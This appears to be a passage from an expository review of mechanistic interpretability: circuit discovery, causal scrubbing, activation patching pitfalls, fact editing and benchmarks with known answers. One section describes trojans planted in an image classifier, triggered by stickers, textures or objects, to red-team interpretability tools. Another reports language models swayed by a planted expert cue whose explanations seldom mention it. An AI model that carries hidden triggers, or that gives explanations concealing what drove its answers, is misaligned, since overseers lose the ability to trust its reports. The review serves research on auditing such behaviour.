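| Previous token | Copies information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has occurred before and passes on where |
| Induction | Does the same job by a different route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
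| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two using altered sentences in which one signal was wrong, and found that position mattered more. Giving the duplicate token and induction heads a false position caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position caused less than 8% of that drop. Attention patterns would not have distinguished these explanations, since the heads attend to the second "John" in either case.

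Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. They suggest that this happened because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later reported similar compensation across ordinary text, so the effect isn't limited to this task.

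The full circuit has 26 heads. It makes up 1.1% of the attention components if each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues set three tests for it, writing F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they mean-ablated every other head, replacing its output with an average. They computed the averages over the sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated.

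**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. The model's score, F(M), was 3.56, and the circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's. Performance alone is a narrow test of faithfulness, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the model, although it left out heads that Wang and colleagues had good evidence for.

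**Completeness** is harder to satisfy. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads K from both should affect both equally, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. Suppose that the model contains two identical mechanisms and a researcher has found only one. The circuit will look faithful, but when the researcher removes that mechanism from both, the circuit fails and the model carries on. There are far too many possible sets K to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and each whole class of heads, and the gaps were small. They then had a program build sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, almost the size of the original effect. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

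**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. With that set removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case. This is a low bar, and they could choose the most favorable set for each head. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

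The failed completeness test is the most informative of these results, because the random and class-by-class tests alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for the failure and published it. They also left the blocks of ordinary neurons untouched throughout, although removing all of these blocks after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

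Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The result is still good evidence for the duplicate-detection part of their account, since the prediction could have failed.

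Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes the language model GPT-5 describing the circuit's main classes of head from memory, but wrongly crediting Anthropic for the work, which Wang and colleagues did at Redwood Research.

### Making a hypothesis precise enough to fail

Researchers who state a claim in ordinary English, such as "these heads move the name", can usually reinterpret it to fit an unfavorable result. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups proposed ways to state such claims so that an experiment could contradict them.

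Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from the study of treatments such as drugs. A drug may affect a patient's health directly or by changing something else, which statisticians call a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output, and applied the method to gender bias. Suppose changing "nurse" to "man" in a prompt shifts the model's preference between "she" and "he" by 4 logits. The researcher then restores "nurse" but gives one neuron the activation it had with "man", and the preference shifts by 1 logit. The neuron's indirect effect is 1, compared with a total effect of 4. If the indirect effect were close to zero, it would be wrong to claim that the neuron carries much of the bias.

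*Causal abstraction* tests a claim about what a component computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the researcher writes down a simple algorithm and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each intermediate step. The researcher then makes an *interchange intervention*, running the network on one input while replacing the activation of one of these parts with its activation on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

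Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network answers 6, and on (4, 5, 9) it answers 18. These answers would be the same if the group held the sum of the last two numbers, or nothing at all. To test the proposal, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but copies in the group's activations from (4, 5, 9). If the group holds the sum of the first two, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, the answer should be 1 + 14 = 15, and if the network doesn't use the group, the answer should still be 6.

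This is a much more specific test than asking whether performance drops, because each hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer. Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures the match by the share of interventions that give the predicted output. The researcher still has to guess both the algorithm and where to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a wrong guess may miss a structure that exists. One response, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), was to train networks to have the desired structure.

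*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that should leave the output unchanged. The researcher again draws a diagram of the proposed computation and matches its steps to parts of the network. The diagram implies which activations are interchangeable. If one part only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation for (5, 6, 7) should work equally well when the input is (8, 0, 4). Any part that the diagram leaves out can take its activation from any input. A program makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can, at random and all at once, from the output back to the input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

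Causal scrubbing penalizes vague hypotheses less than wrong ones. The hypothesis that the whole network matters allows almost no swaps and passes easily, so readers need to consider how specific a hypothesis is when they interpret its score. Redwood Research tested an explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the normal network and 0% is the result of shuffling the labels, two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%.

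*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of the standard account of *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. After "Dursley" has appeared in a text, for example, such a head makes "ley" more likely to follow "Durs". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head then finds the token marked "Durs" and copies it. Working with a two-layer model, the researchers recovered 90% of the heads' contribution to performance when they tested the claim about what the head copies, 79% for the claim about how earlier tokens are marked, and 51% for the claim about how the head searches for a match. When they tested all three claims together, they recovered only 35%. Allowing for matches of up to three tokens and for information from other heads raised the total to 86%. They preferred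 this version to another that reached 91%, because it explained more of what the heads were doing.

The indirect-object circuit also did poorly when Alexandre Variengien, one of its discoverers, tested it with two versions of causal scrubbing. In the more lenient version, which let the MLP layers work normally, the logit difference was 50% of its original value. In the other, which kept only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it was 22%. Results varied greatly between sentences, but each average covered 100 sentences and had an uncertainty of only about six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between these scores and the 87% reported in the paper.

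Variengien attributes the gap to resampling doing more damage than mean ablation here, and to scrubbing testing particular paths between heads, whereas the faithfulness test lets any signal pass between heads in the circuit. The results made him think the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, though he did not think they were low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behavior, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description. This reading seems fair and agrees with the failed completeness test.

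Nobody knew what score should count as a pass. A researcher commenting on the Redwood Research post worried that the method set the bar too high for a real circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said in a later review that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research within months. He thought others had not adopted it partly because scrubbing makes explanations look bad. He may be right, but he also says the method was annoying to implement, which would be enough to discourage many people. Even a high score is not conclusive. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of false hypotheses that passed because errors on different inputs canceled out.

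Redwood Research wanted automatic checks in place of "grit and researcher judgment" because, it said, personal judgment would not scale to larger models and larger teams. This sounds like Daston and Galison's mechanical objectivity, but Redwood did not mention the fear one would expect from their account, that researchers would project their own theories onto the network.

### Automating the search

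Finding the indirect-object circuit took a long series of patching experiments, and researchers decided after each one where to look next. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided this kind of work into three steps. First, researchers choose a behavior, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. Second, they decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or single neurons. Third, they patch repeatedly to remove every connection that the behavior doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with a program called ACDC.

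ACDC starts with all the connections and works from the output back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model, using a standard measure called KL divergence. It deletes the connection for good if

D(after removal) − D(before removal) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With τ at 0.01, a removal that raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.204 goes ahead, and one that raises it to 0.230 does not. Because the program compares each step only with the one before, small losses can add up. A hundred deletions costing 0.009 each would raise the divergence by 0.9.

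In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues also ran a negative control on a model with reset weights, which should contain no circuit. In at least some settings, two other methods still found groups of components that scored well on this model, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

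ACDC automated the choice of which connection to test next and whether to keep it. The researcher still chose the behavior, the prompts, the measure, the size of the parts and τ, and these choices had large effects. On two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which Redwood Research had argued against. In one case, the order in which it visited the connections also changed the result. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing a head that lowers the score looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Researchers still had to work out what the remaining components did, which in the indirect-object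 study had required separate experiments for each class of head.

For the language model tasks, Conmy and colleagues also relied on human judgment, scoring ACDC by its agreement with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. They warn that those circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. If ACDC found a real connection that the earlier researchers had missed, it counted as a mistake.

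## What an intervention leaves undecided

Researchers can measure an intervention's effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. An early example comes from work on editing facts in language models, where it seemed natural to assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

### Locating a fact and changing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to locate facts in the model with a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. They took a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. On average, restoring the early MLP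 layers (blocks of ordinary neurons) had the largest effect. They therefore designed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, for individual facts, whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strong. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood, trying nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The layer of the edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

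Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Their other experiments, which involved erasing facts, strengthening them and using different editing methods, are more convincing. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the rest for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

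Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others supply. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. If that is right, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer, although many earlier studies had used edits to confirm a location. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the model carries the information. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

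### Scores that change with the method

The location that activation patching identifies depends on how the researcher disrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which was much less visible with swapped subjects. Across the settings tested, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

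Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never normally enters. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small provides some evidence for this. Its name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When they swapped one name for the other, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed, but noise split the heads' attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. They recommend swapping where possible, but they don't say that results obtained with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

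The measure of success can hide a component. After the swap, the model gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the negative name movers, which work against the correct name, lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold for detection. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, revealed the head. The results also depended on which word was changed. Changing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three name movers, while replacing the names at their first mention revealed all of them under almost every method.

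Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar problems with scores for whole circuits. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although they had described the circuit as a set of connections. Ablating connections instead raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the correct name was larger in the circuit alone than in the full model. Using activations from other sentences for the ablation, instead of average activations, lowered the score.

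A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 71%, but averaging the two percentages (50% and 200%) gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average may hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

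Some of this variation can be explained. One of the tiny transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information, so the connection looks essential, but copying in its value from another input changes nothing, so it looks unnecessary. The official list of correct connections was based on setting values to zero, while ACDC was copying them from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues corrected the list to match ACDC's method, ACDC and two other programs recovered it perfectly.

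The paper concludes that defining the best circuit for a set of prompts requires specifying the ablation and the measure. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, which mean ablation leaves untested. The conclusion seems right, but it doesn't justify all the variation in results, because averaging the same numbers in two ways doesn't correspond to two different tasks.

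### Effects that the intervention creates

Features often seem to lie along directions in activation space, so researchers began to patch single directions instead of whole components. *Distributed alignment search* uses optimization to look for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it.

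Their simplest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

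Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third neuron is still 1. The patch has used variation in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally 0.

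Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and once in the running list of numbers that all layers add to. In the results below, 100% means patching removed the model's average preference for the correct name, and a higher figure means patching reversed it.

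| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that can't affect later layers | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the running list | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the corresponding part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, as in the small network. Many such directions are possible because the layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, which leaves at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space with no effect on anything later in the model.

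Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third neuron of the small network, the only one that carries the input to the output. When they removed the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching from input 5 into input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

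That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the third neuron's direction gives 5 again and passes, but so does the misleading direction. This happens because the network has a single output, so the removal leaves the same direction whichever one the researcher started with. The example therefore shows that the test doesn't separate good directions from bad ones in every network, though it doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2.

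Wu and colleagues also objected to the measure. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to change the answer.

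The deeper disagreement is over whether to call these directions an "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard them as real facts about how a network stores information. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could equally describe the layer as containing two directions that carry the information and normally cancel out. They find this implausible, because their results suggest that most MLP layers between two communicating components would need such a pair. The whole-layer result supports their practical warning either way. If replacing everything in a layer has no effect, a large effect from replacing one part of it is poor evidence that the layer contributes to the model's normal answer.

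Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. An edit can therefore also work by activating a dormant route, whether or not the fact was stored in the edited weights. This may explain why ROME works at so many layers.

Compensation, such as that of the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and when researchers remove it, later heads add 2 more than before. The researchers measure a loss of 1, which is the head's contribution minus the response of everything downstream. McGrath and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in large language models in *The Hydra Effect*.

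### Several explanations for one network

Careful measurement would fix many of these problems, but several explanations may still fit all the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that many different circuits and algorithms fitted one small network.

A hypothetical network has to say whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it might check for "first on, second off" and for the reverse. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four switch settings. Intervening on the intermediate steps could show which one the network uses, but only if the researcher knows where each step would be. A researcher who is free to look for the steps anywhere in the network may find a good match for both algorithms.

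How many explanations fit a network depends on what the researcher accepts as a match, such as reproducing the network's outputs or passing a set of interventions. Stricter criteria would leave fewer explanations. A result about a small network also can't show how many explanations would fit a large one.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that causal abstraction can align almost any algorithm with any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

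In the network that adds three numbers, patching from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should give 12 if a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers and 15 if it holds the sum of the last two. An unrestricted mapping can read all three numbers from both sets of activations, then write in an activation that makes the network output whichever answer the hypothesis predicts. The result would match either hypothesis, because the mapping performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

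For this trick to work, the layer has to keep different inputs distinct, since no mapping can recover a difference that the layer has erased. Some activation must also produce each answer that the mapping needs. Many layers probably come close to meeting both conditions, so the more important assumption is that the mapping is unrestricted. Distributed alignment search restricts the mapping to directions, which rules out most such tricks, but its results are evidence for an algorithm only if networks store the relevant information along directions. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, since a more powerful probe can find more information, but what it finds is weaker evidence.

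### Stricter rules of inference in 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to keep claims closer to the evidence. Joshi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues offer general rules. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) and *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) propose particular experiments and controls. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses statistical guarantees. Their requirements differ considerably, as we can see by applying each to the claim that one attention head makes a model add rather than subtract.

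| Proposal | What a researcher would have to do |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Define the exact effect, the permitted interventions and the rival explanations that would give the same results |
| Hu and colleagues | Ask whether a single head is the right unit, what it does, how it depends on other parts, and whether the account holds under other conditions |
| Quirke | Copy the head's activation into a subtraction prompt and show that the model adds |
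| Eftekharizadeh | Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled labels for addition and subtraction, and show that the real labels give a larger effect |
| He and colleagues | Set a required success rate and keep sampling interventions until the risk of a false claim is below a stated level |

Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, to explain why researchers need to list rival explanations. A magnet can reveal the difference between the filings, but looking at them or weighing them can't. Similarly, a patching result supports every explanation that predicts it, and the researcher should say which ones those are.

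In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were judged open to a reading stronger than the evidence supported. This measure is rough because it assigns a strength to common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. The paper reporting the study also gives a rather pessimistic assessment of claims of the form "for this input, removing the head would have changed the answer". A researcher can run a network again on the same input, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, and the paper discusses this too.

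Hu and colleagues propose rules that set no pass mark and would be hard to enforce, but one of the rules partly addresses non-uniqueness. They suggest looking for whatever stays the same when the details change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different heads carried it out. A claim about the algorithm might therefore hold even if the list of heads is not unique, but it would still be open to Sutter's objection unless researchers also restricted the mapping.

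Quirke tested attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing five heads from one of the models, Qwen, badly damaged its arithmetic with clock times. A probe could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. This was good evidence, by the usual standards, that the leading head had a role in the computation.

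Quirke then copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but control activations, taken from a prompt that required the same operation as the target, raised it by 1.338. The patch had apparently moved general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested transferred a computation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

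A head that fails the transfer test may still have a role in addition, because it might help only in combination with other activations that the subtraction prompt lacks. Quirke's method did recover some states that are known to transfer, so it can detect some, but those states were of a different kind. The results are evidence against the claim that a head carries an instruction that also works in other prompts, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it contributes to addition where it normally operates.

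Eftekharizadeh proposes a more flexible standard, in which the control must suit the variable that the claim is about. The test case was whether a model, when explaining its answer, reuses the information that caused it. Each question came with a sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

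In the strongest case, a set of directions predicted very accurately which option the expert had named, and intervening on it changed the explanation stage more than intervening on random directions with similar geometry did. But directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the expert had named. The rest might depend on it. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control only that the claim has not been established, because the model might use the information by a route that nobody tested.

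He and colleagues address a more basic weakness, that researchers estimate a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the truth. In their language-model tests, this practice endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. They propose to keep sampling until the evidence meets a fixed standard, and they prove a lower limit on the average number of interventions needed:

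N ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of a false claim, and D* is the average information that one intervention provides against the closest possible network for which the claim is false. If α is 5% and D* is 0.01, the researcher needs at least 300 interventions on average. No number of interventions is enough if D* is zero, as it is when a researcher tries to distinguish two networks that behave identically by looking only at their inputs and outputs.

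They applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered a claim of the form "at most k heads are sufficient", the candidate sets of heads, and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. This is impressive because researchers rarely know in advance how much evidence a claim about a mechanism will need.

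The form of the claim explains much of this success. To certify that some set of three heads is sufficient, a researcher needs to find only one such set. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient means ruling out every smaller set, and testing all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Neither result shows that the set is unique or what algorithm it runs. Certification therefore doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and Sutter raised, because several explanations can fit even a certified claim.

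The models also differed internally despite behaving alike. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set had two heads in one model and three in the other two. The size of a circuit in one model is therefore weak evidence of its size in another, even if the same developer made both and they perform equally well.

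## Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can't score an explanation of a network without knowing the correct one, and most interpretability methods face this problem. Conmy and colleagues, for example, could test ACDC on language models only against circuits that might themselves be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to designing a microscope lens with nothing familiar to look at through it. Researchers have therefore tried to make test cases with known answers, equivalent to Hacking's labeled grid.

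### Building the network from a program

Tracr is a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Instructions that work on each position separately become feedforward layers, and instructions that gather information from other positions become attention heads.

One short program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are x's. It marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages their marks. For "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network Tracr builds from this program keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so anyone testing a probe or a patching method knows where it should find each variable.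 Miller and colleagues found with this network that the right answer can still depend on the kind of ablation.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own axis, so a method that looks at single axes will do better on them than on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a compression step that squeezed the variables into fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's needed six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer closely matched the original's (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), so the program described the compressed network less exactly. The network seemed to have switched from storing each number's destination as a set of categories to storing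 it as a single quantity.

Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method. They add that failure would not be conclusive either, because some methods might depend on properties that only real networks have.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a known circuit and trains an ordinary transformer to implement it. The training penalizes wrong outputs, both on ordinary inputs and when a circuit component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input. An earlier method used only these penalties, so a network could satisfy them while also computing things outside the circuit. For example, if the circuit adds two numbers, one attention head outside it could add the first number again and another could subtract it. The two would cancel, so the output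 would be right even under interventions on the circuit. To prevent this, *InterpBench* also intervenes on components outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the output.

The collection has 86 networks, of which 85 run small programs and one runs a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much as in a normally trained network. However, when they replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation), components outside the circuits affected the output. Zero ablation is unreliable, but they concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

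They used 16 of the networks to compare circuit-finding methods. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Conmy and colleagues had not been able to tell which of the two was better using circuits found by hand. *Edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without running it, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

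This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and this would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. It also weakens their argument that a method which fails on such small networks will fail on the largest language models, where small gradients might not be a problem. Success on these networks is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model, since each network does one task and a language model does many.

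### Planting a flaw in an image classifier

Researchers can also plant a behavior in a network and let training determine the mechanism. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an image classifier 12 *trojans*, hidden rules that produce a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. A smiley-face sticker made the network classify a picture as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. Other triggers were textures, such as elephant skin, applied to the whole picture. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network classify a photograph as a cicada 30.8% of the time. Planting a sticker or texture trojan required changing only about one training image in 3,000.

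Casper and colleagues first tested 16 kinds of saliency map on pictures that already contained a sticker. This was a large advantage, because the maps only had to highlight the sticker. Most still had trouble beating an edge detector, the same control that had exposed weaknesses in saliency maps in 2018.

They then tried nine methods that generate or assemble images without needing an example of the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no method got people above 50% on average. Feature visualization that represented images as frequencies, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's did, showed no convincing success. A version that used a small network to generate the image was among the best methods when applied to the output neuron. No method worked in general for textures.

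A high score on this test would be good evidence that a tool helps people find flaws they don't already know about, which is closer to practical use than recovering a circuit. But someone auditing a real network has no list of eight options to choose from. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find. Casper and colleagues consider the object triggers the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to connect forks with food. They are unsure how much a failure on their test counts against a tool.

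### Agreed tests for language models

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a normally trained large language model works internally. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), instead standardized the models, tasks, altered prompts and scoring, which had varied between studies. Researchers submit results to one of two tracks, and the organizers score them on private test data. On the indirect-object task, for example, the private sentences contain names absent from the public ones.

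The first track compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose that m is 4 for the whole model and 0 for the empty one. A circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Another circuit might reach 5, or 1.25, by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. That is an improvement for someone looking for the parts that help the model, but a mistake for someone trying to describe everything the model does.

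Earlier studies had often mixed up these aims, so the benchmark has a score for each. Both are calculated from f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so an f of 1.25 raises it. The other is the average distance between f and 1, which penalizes 1.25 as much as 0.75. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Its average distance ranged from 0 to 0.22 across models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

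Mueller and colleagues also included a network they had trained, in the style of InterpBench, to contain a known circuit. Patching every connection individually, the slow procedure that the gradient methods approximate, gave the best result on GPT-2 small (a distance of 0.02). On the network with the known circuit, the same procedure ranked a true connection above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the procedure is so slow. The two results come from different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a circuit's performance as proof that a method has found the right parts.

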